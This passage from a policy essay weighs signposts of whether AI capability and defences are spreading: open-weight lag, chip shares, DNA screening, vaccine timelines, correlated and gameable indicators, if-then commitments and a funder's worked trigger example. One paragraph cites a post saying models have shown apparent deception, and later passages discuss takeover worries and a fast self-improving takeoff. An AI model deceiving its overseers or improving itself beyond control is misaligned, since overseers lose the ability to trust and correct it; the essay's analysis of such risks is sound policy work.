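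For buildings, the unit is the amount of clean air supplied per person, counting ventilation, filtration and germicidal light together. A standard model of airborne infection gives the risk to one person in a shared room as

P = 1 − e^(−k/Q),

where Q is the supply of clean air and k covers everything else, such as how infectious the disease is and how long people stay. If the risk is 20% during a working day, tripling the clean air reduces it to about 7%.

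The effect on a whole epidemic is smaller, because people also infect each other at home and in buildings without the equipment. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others on average, half of those infections happen in upgraded buildings, and the upgrade prevents two-thirds of them there. The average falls to about 1.7, so the epidemic still grows, but each doubling takes roughly 1.8 times as long. A survey of installed equipment would overstate even this smaller effect, since some owners switch off machines that are noisy or expensive to run. Air quality measurements in occupied rooms would be more reliable than purchase records.

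### Vaccines and treatments

Slowing an epidemic is valuable mainly because it gives time for defences such as vaccines to arrive. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine to complete a large trial on 2 December, 326 days later. An international programme, the 100 Days Mission, aims to cut that interval to 100 days.

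Even 100 days is a long time if nothing else slows the disease. Starting from 100 infections and doubling every week, an outbreak would reach two million by day 100. With the cleaner air in the previous example, it would double about every twelve and a half days and reach about 25,000. The numbers are invented, but they show why one biological defence can't be judged alone, because a vaccine programme that fails against the faster outbreak could contain the slower one.

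The time from sequence to first dose also leaves out most of the wait. Low-income countries waited more than twice as long for adequate coverage as scientists took to develop the vaccine. IFP's guide mentions approvals in each country and reluctance to be vaccinated as bottlenecks that may take years to clear. AI that designs better molecules won't remove either. A useful record would give separate dates for the first authorised dose, for enough doses to protect health workers, and for wide coverage in the poorest countries. It would give the same dates for treatments, which may also need more hospital staff, and governments can't stockpile staff.

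Gronvall wants governments to spend more on vaccine development and hospital preparedness because screening is only one defence among many. Those investments would also help against natural pandemics, so they are worth making even if AI never helps a terrorist.

### Setting levels for biology

For DNA screening, IFP's targets are a sensible standard for judging whether the path is opening, if independent testers measure them. Coverage of 80% with 90% effectiveness would still leave a persistent attacker some chance, but it would make an attempt much riskier. Signs of an opening path before 2030 would be published pass rates from NIST's tests, an American law that covers private customers, and a legal duty to screen orders in China. The path would be closing if October 2027 passed without verified software in use, or if NIST's tests showed that most certified suppliers missed dangerous orders.

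The levels for the other defences are more arbitrary. A government could reasonably claim good early detection if, in blind exercises, it raised an alarm within a week of sampling and missed fewer than one marker in ten. For airborne protection, it could aim for a 90-day supply of fitted respirators for every essential worker. For vaccines, a full rehearsal that produced authorised doses in 100 days would be strong evidence, particularly if manufacturers in several regions took part. For any of these defences, new spending alone shouldn't count as a sign that the path is opening.

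The November policy is a modest sign that the path is opening, because it adds testing and penalties to a previously voluntary system. It would be a stronger sign if NIST's funding were secure. Budgets and equipment counts for detection, clean air and vaccines can't show whether the path is opening or closing without results from exercises.

A new randomised trial would be more informative about the threat than any further benchmark. If novices with AI completed the core tasks at least twice as often as those without it, and most suppliers still didn't screen, that would be a serious sign that the distributed path is closing. Researchers would need about 500 participants, more than three times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. They would also have to publish faster. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and released the results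 in February 2026, a delay about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the models tested.

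## Reading the signposts together

Judging whether the distributed path is opening means weighing about a dozen measures that disagree, come out at different times and depend on people with different interests. The table lists the main ones with their latest values. The column on gaming is a judgement about how easily someone with a stake in the result could improve the figure without changing what it measures.

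| What it measures | Who produces it | How often | How easily gamed | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General lag and gap of open-weight models | Epoch AI | Twice since October 2025 | Fairly easily, by training towards public tests | 4–6 months and 8 ECI points (May 2026) |
| Lag on private benchmarks | Independent analysts | Once | Less easily | 8–10 months (first half of 2026) |
| Time to reproduce cyber capability | AISI, CAISI, Epoch AI | After some major open-weight releases | Not easily | 4–7 months |
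| Five leading developers' share of operating chips | Epoch AI | Once, nine months late | Hard to fake, easy to hide | 38% (December 2025) |
| Days from first internal use to general release | Developers | With some releases | Very easily, because developers choose the start date | 13 days for Gemini 4 Argon, from first restricted access |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | Anthropic | Irregularly | Very easily, because its own models do the rating | 26% (August 2026) |
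| Developers with named outside testers | Future of Life Institute | About every six months | Fairly easily, by choosing lenient testers | 4 of 9 (June 2026) |
| Share of reported open-source flaws with a patch | Anthropic | Every few months | Fairly easily, by changing which flaws count | 12% (November 2026) |
| Time hospitals and utilities take to install patches | Nobody | Never | Unknown | Unknown |
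| Share of DNA suppliers that screen | Nobody yet; NIST plans tests | Never | Not easily, if the tests are blind | Unknown |
| Novices' success at laboratory tasks | Hong and colleagues | Once | Not easily | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without (2025) |

Followers' capability is much better measured than anyone's defences. Simply adding up the available readings would therefore mostly show how fast capability spreads, and almost nothing about how well hospitals, for example, are defended.

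Dutch water planners have faced a similar problem in deciding when to raise dikes or store more fresh water. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) distinguishes signposts that track outside conditions, such as sea level, from those that track results, such as flood damage. Sea level tends to give earlier warning because fewer other things affect it, but flood damage is more likely to persuade officials because preventing it is their job. Lags and chip shares are like sea level in this respect, and breaches and outbreaks are like flood damage. For example, a hospital board may well ignore a shrinking cyber lag until criminals attack a nearby hospital.

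The planners also calculate how soon a signpost could reveal a change. They simulated many possible weather records for a world that warms by 4°C by 2100. In half of them, a statistically significant trend in the shortage of rainfall appeared by some point between about 2025 and 2035.

A similar calculation suggests that a trend in the lag would be slow to detect. Suppose analysts measure the lag every three months, and each reading has a random error of about three months. If open-weight models fell another 1.7 months behind each year, analysts would need about three and a half years of readings to have an even chance of detecting the trend at the usual 5% significance level. If the models fell another six months behind each year, analysts would still need about a year and a half of readings.

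### Lag and deployment time

Because a shorter lag both spreads capability and leaves defenders less time, it has to be read against the deployment time. If L is the lag for a dangerous capability, D is the deployment time of the matching defence, and followers count as close when they are less than twelve months behind, the distributed path needs

D < L < 12 months.

Suppose the cyber lag falls from six months to three, and defenders get no extra warning from forecasts. An organisation that installs patches in eleven days is still safe by a wide margin. A water company that takes five months had a month to spare and is now two months too late. The shorter lag should therefore raise an observer's confidence in the distributed path for the first organisation's sector and lower it for the water sector.

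If a defence takes more than twelve months to deploy, no lag satisfies both conditions. Most biological defences take that long unless they are ready in advance. One solution is to have different lags for different capabilities. Followers could stay four months behind in programming and two years behind in virology if developers removed or withheld the biological knowledge. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had quite different lags in hacking and in general ability, so such differences can occur, but nobody has shown that every follower would withhold a dangerous capability.

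The most useful figure to publish would therefore be L − D for each dangerous capability and each sector, but only L is currently available for most of them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Signposts become much stronger in combination if they are independent. Take someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the path is opening. Two independent readings, each twice as likely if it is opening, multiply the odds by four:

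(3/7) × 2 × 2 = 12/7, or about 63%.

If the second reading only repeats the first, the probability stays at 46%. With five readings like the first, it is 93% if they are independent and 46% if they are copies.

Real indicators usually overlap in part. Suppose a good reading has a 60% chance if the path is opening and a 30% chance if it isn't. Let ω be the probability that a second indicator merely copies the first. After one good reading, the likelihood ratio of another is

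LR₂ = (ω + (1 − ω) × 0.6) / (ω + (1 − ω) × 0.3).

At ω = 0.5 this is 1.23, and the second reading raises the probability from 46% to only 51%.

The measures in the table overlap considerably. AISI and CAISI both tested GLM-5.2, so any peculiarity of that model affects both estimates. General indices draw on some of the same public benchmarks. VulnCheck's count of patches and Anthropic's count both start from flaws that Anthropic reported. Haasnoot and colleagues warned in 2018 that planners will become overconfident unless they correct for correlated signposts.

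A simple precaution is to give each of the four conditions for a distributed path one combined ratio, however many measurements it has. This stops the condition with the most measurements from dominating the result. Some overlap remains because the conditions can affect one another. A shortage of chips, for example, is one reason why followers' models fall behind.

### When a measure becomes a target

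Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it for its own sake. The signposts are vulnerable to this because they could affect regulation, investment and sales. A developer can train towards a benchmark, report a later date for first internal use, or hire a lax outside tester. A software project could improve its patch rate by rejecting more reports as invalid.

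Gaming weakens a good result in the same way as overlap. Using the same 60% and 30%, let g be the probability that a developer can produce a good result whatever the truth. If g is 0.5, the likelihood ratio of a good reading falls from 2 to 1.23, and it raises a 30% probability to 35% instead of 46%. A bad reading keeps its full strength, because it can only come from a developer whose gaming failed or who didn't try:

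LR = (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57.

That lowers 30% to about 20%. When developers want to do well on a measure, a poor result therefore deserves more attention than a good one.

Discounting a result for its producer's bias requires knowing which result the producer wants. If a leading company favours controlled access, a short cyber lag deserves less weight when that company reports it. The makers of the open-weight model may also want a short lag because it advertises their model. If so, agreement between the two companies is weaker confirmation than it looks.

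Independent testers can help by keeping the questions secret, replacing them often, and publishing the threshold in advance so that nobody can change it later. They can also pair measures that are hard to cheat on at the same time. For example, if a software project rejected valid reports to raise its patch rate, attackers would still find the flaws, and the number of breaches would eventually reveal the cheating.

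### Tying readings to decisions

If a government waits for a reading before discussing what it means, people will interpret it to suit plans they already had. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, propose deciding on the response in advance. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which a prearranged action begins. Each policy also has a sell-by date, when it stops meeting its objectives, which comes sooner in some futures than in others. For the freshwater supply and flood defences of one Dutch lake region, they estimated that the existing plan would last about 30 years and that modest improvements would add another ten.

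The latest safe date for a decision is the date the current policy stops working minus the time needed to put the next one in place. If a ban on releasing a hacking tool will stop working in eighteen months and hospitals need a year to install the alternative, the government has to decide within six months. Waiting for clear evidence that the ban has failed would leave hospitals exposed for a year.

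The strength of evidence required should depend on the action. Haasnoot and colleagues (2018) suggest calling a signal strong if there is less than a 5% chance of seeing the trend by luck, and weak if the chance is under 25%. Weak signals can justify research or preparation, but large investments usually need strong ones, unless they take so long to build that waiting for a strong signal would be dangerous.

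The trigger value also needs testing, because it can be set so cautiously that it causes false alarms or so loosely that it prompts action too late. In *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans connect trigger values with the outcomes they lead to. AI policymakers could do the same by testing a proposed trigger in many simulated futures before adopting it.

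The method has spread widely in climate planning. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, reviewed 238 papers, 167 of them with case studies, and found guidance documents in use in several countries. But most of these applications concern water, coasts or farming, where planners often have decades to act, so success there is weak evidence that the method works when the whole buffer lasts half a year.

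AI companies have a simpler version. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. In his main example, the capability is guiding a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that help, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

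Karnofsky thinks such a commitment can appeal to people who disagree about timing. People who expect the capability soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive can expect little more than testing. Because most tests are easier than the real task, he suggests acting when a model seems close to the capability instead of waiting for proof.

His example binds one developer, and the storage rule would prevent an open-weight release. A distributed path also needs commitments from defenders. For example, if a closed model completes AISI's simulated network in at least half of its attempts, water companies would have to set up offline backups and tighter access controls within four months, and developers would have to withhold open-weight models with that ability until the water companies had done so. Companies have only partly complied with much less demanding commitments,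 so someone would need the authority to enforce this one.

People may also quietly move a threshold as they approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, suggests acting on the commitments people would have written in 2020. It argues that models have since shown, or nearly shown, the behaviour those commitments would have covered, including apparent deception, and that developers should pause because nobody knows the right safeguards. This is a useful check on drifting standards, but people can easily remember the thresholds that models have crossed and forget the ones that turned out to be mistaken. A dated public record of each threshold, with reasons for every later change, would remove the need to guess what people would have written.

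### A worked example for a funder

A hypothetical foundation with $100 million a year can pay for defence, such as patching and DNA screening, or support a single secured project, meaning one closely guarded effort to build advanced AI safely on everyone's behalf. The figures that follow are invented, except for the thresholds, which come from earlier sections.

The foundation thinks there is a 30% chance that the distributed path is opening. Defence would still have some value on the other path, because criminals would have older models, so it gives defence 30% of the weight there. If doubling either budget adds the same benefit however large the budget already is, the best share for defence is

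x = p + (1 − p) × 0.3,

where p is the probability that the distributed path is opening. At p = 30%, defence gets 51%, which the foundation rounds to $50 million. Two good independent readings would justify about $74 million, but two copies of one reading would justify only $62 million. Double counting would misplace $12 million a year.

The foundation will move money to the secured project if the lag on private benchmarks exceeds twelve months and, at the same time, the five leading developers use more than half of the world's operating chips. If each reading is half as likely on an opening path as on a closing one, and the two are independent, p falls to about 10% and the defence budget to $37 million. But the readings overlap, so the foundation will cut the defence budget only to $40 million.

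**The waiting period.** It then waits six months and checks both readings again, in case a new open-weight model has cut the lag. Meanwhile it inspects the secured project and signs no long defence grants. Let f be the probability that the alarm is false. Waiting is worthwhile if

f × (cost of moving wrongly) > (1 − f) × (cost of delay).

If a wrong move would waste $6 million by breaking up experienced teams, and a six-month delay would cost $2 million, the foundation should wait whenever f is above 25%.

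The $10 million goes back to defence if the private lag stays below nine months for a year, or if the developers' share of chips falls below 45% in two successive estimates. The thresholds for moving the money and returning it are set apart so that a single release can't send it back and forth. The foundation also withdraws its support if the project refuses outside inspectors, regardless of the other readings. The foundation funds the project one year at a time so that it can reverse the decision.

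Suppose the lag is 13 months in March 2027 and the chip share is 53%. If a new model reduces the lag to ten months by September, the foundation makes no grant. If the lag is still 13 months and the chip share is still above half, the foundation makes its first one-year grant.

One remaining weakness is that the chip estimate for March might not be available until December, so the foundation may gain more from spending $1 million on faster estimates than from refining its formula. Another is that the trigger deliberately omits the patch rate, because a low rate could mean either that defence needs more money or that money doesn't help. A year of extra funding could settle which is true. If maintainers were still patching fewer than a quarter of serious flaws within 90 days at the end of that year, the foundation could review its whole plan.

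### How rival camps read the same figures

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang favour restricting dangerous capabilities. Toner summarises their paper as proposing to track advanced chips, secure the weights of models that people could misuse, and build in technical safeguards. On this view, a short cyber lag and a large backlog of unpatched flaws are reasons to tighten control. Concentrated chip ownership would make that control easier, since governments would have fewer companies to supervise.

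The objection is that restrictions on a fixed capability work only for a limited time. If the capability's cost fell at the ImageNet pace, and inspectors could notice only projects costing at least a hundredth as much as the original, control would fail after about 43 months, or sooner if somebody published the weights. Supporters could reply that 43 months is far longer than the present buffer, and that hospitals could do a lot in that time.

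In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan start from much the same reading but reach the opposite conclusion. They put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. If restrictions gain so little time, they argue, governments should urgently invest in resilience. Restrictions strict enough to gain more time would have to cover open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones.

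Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The Commerce Department's June ban on foreign access to two Claude models looks extraordinary on all three counts. They consider voluntary testing before release much milder, and accept that it can give defenders time.

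Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical case is automated bug-finding. Tools that detect flaws on a scale no human could match have been free for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The backlog of unpatched open-source flaws seriously weakens this comparison. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a rough transition and name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended. They blame weak government for the lack of investment and may be right, but weak government also makes their remedy less likely to arrive on time.

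The two camps mostly agree about the lag but disagree about which side of the inequality governments can change. Restriction raises L, and resilience lowers D. Measuring how many months each dollar or rule adds to L − D would help settle the disagreement. Z.ai came close to one of Mythos Preview's results within about four months even though Anthropic had restricted the model, which is evidence against restriction. But relying on resilience also looks doubtful, because no hospital sector has yet shown a comparable improvement in D.

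The disagreement may be narrower than it sounds. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two and worry at least as much about AI takeover as about misuse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are an exception and openly want to prevent access indefinitely.

Other critics expect a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that every signpost comes too late. The model of a compounding lead gives their argument some support. In it, the gap passes the closing level of 14 ECI points after about nine months. If that reading took another nine months to appear, as Epoch's figures on chip use did, the gap would by then be almost 40 points. After the foundation's six-month wait, it would be nearly 80.

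With a one-month reporting delay, however, the gap would be only about 16 points when the warning came. The model is therefore a stronger argument against slow signposts and long waiting periods than against signposts in general. Leading developers could reduce the danger by reporting internal progress monthly, and the foundation could shorten its wait if outsiders confirmed that one developer had doubled its pace.

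If a takeoff lasted only weeks, even monthly reports would be too slow to track it. The Dutch planners accept that abrupt changes may give no usable signal, and that some decisions have to be made before any signal appears. For AI, that is a reason to prepare now, with backups, respirators and the means to slow computing power. Someone who thinks such a fast takeoff is likely should give the table very little weight.

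### The AI Power Disparity Index

A single score would be easier to follow than eleven rows. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose one for the changing distribution of power over AI. They treat power as a relation between two actors, A and B, and describe it with six components:

(A's resources, A's means of using them, B's affected actions, the change in their probability, the cost to A, the cost to B).

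If a cloud company could cut off a developer, for example, its chips would be the resource and the threat to end the contract would be the means. The costs would depend on how much the company needs the developer's payments and how quickly the developer could find other chips. This approach improves on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which has the same value whether customers can leave immediately or have no alternative.

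The index has no values yet. Kim and colleagues start with four groups: universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments. They suggest choosing the indicators through the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own until the answers settle. That should reduce the influence of the most powerful participants, but experts from AI companies would still help design a measure of their own power.

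For the distributed path, the index's biggest problem is that it groups technology companies into one sector. The path depends heavily on differences within that sector, such as those between OpenAI and Z.ai or between Google and a start-up that rents its chips. The designers say they could divide the sector into separate companies, which would be necessary for this purpose. The index also measures power but not protection, so it could improve while hospitals remained exposed.

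Averaging can also hide a weak condition. Suppose the four conditions of a distributed path are scored out of 100, with close followers, access to chips and safety methods each at 80 and defences at 10. The ordinary average is 62.5, and the geometric mean (the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together) is about 48. Because the path needs all four conditions, the lowest score, 10, is the best summary.

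Kim and colleagues recognise that one number can't fully capture power, and plan to publish profiles of each actor and each relationship alongside any total. Those profiles would probably be more useful than the total, which actors would also be tempted to game. A related proposal, the AI Pluralism Index, assesses how far the people affected by AI can shape its aims, data, safeguards and use. Mushkani (2025) applies it to individual producers in *Measuring What Matters*, so a company could consult the public well and score highly even if it were the only one left at the frontier.
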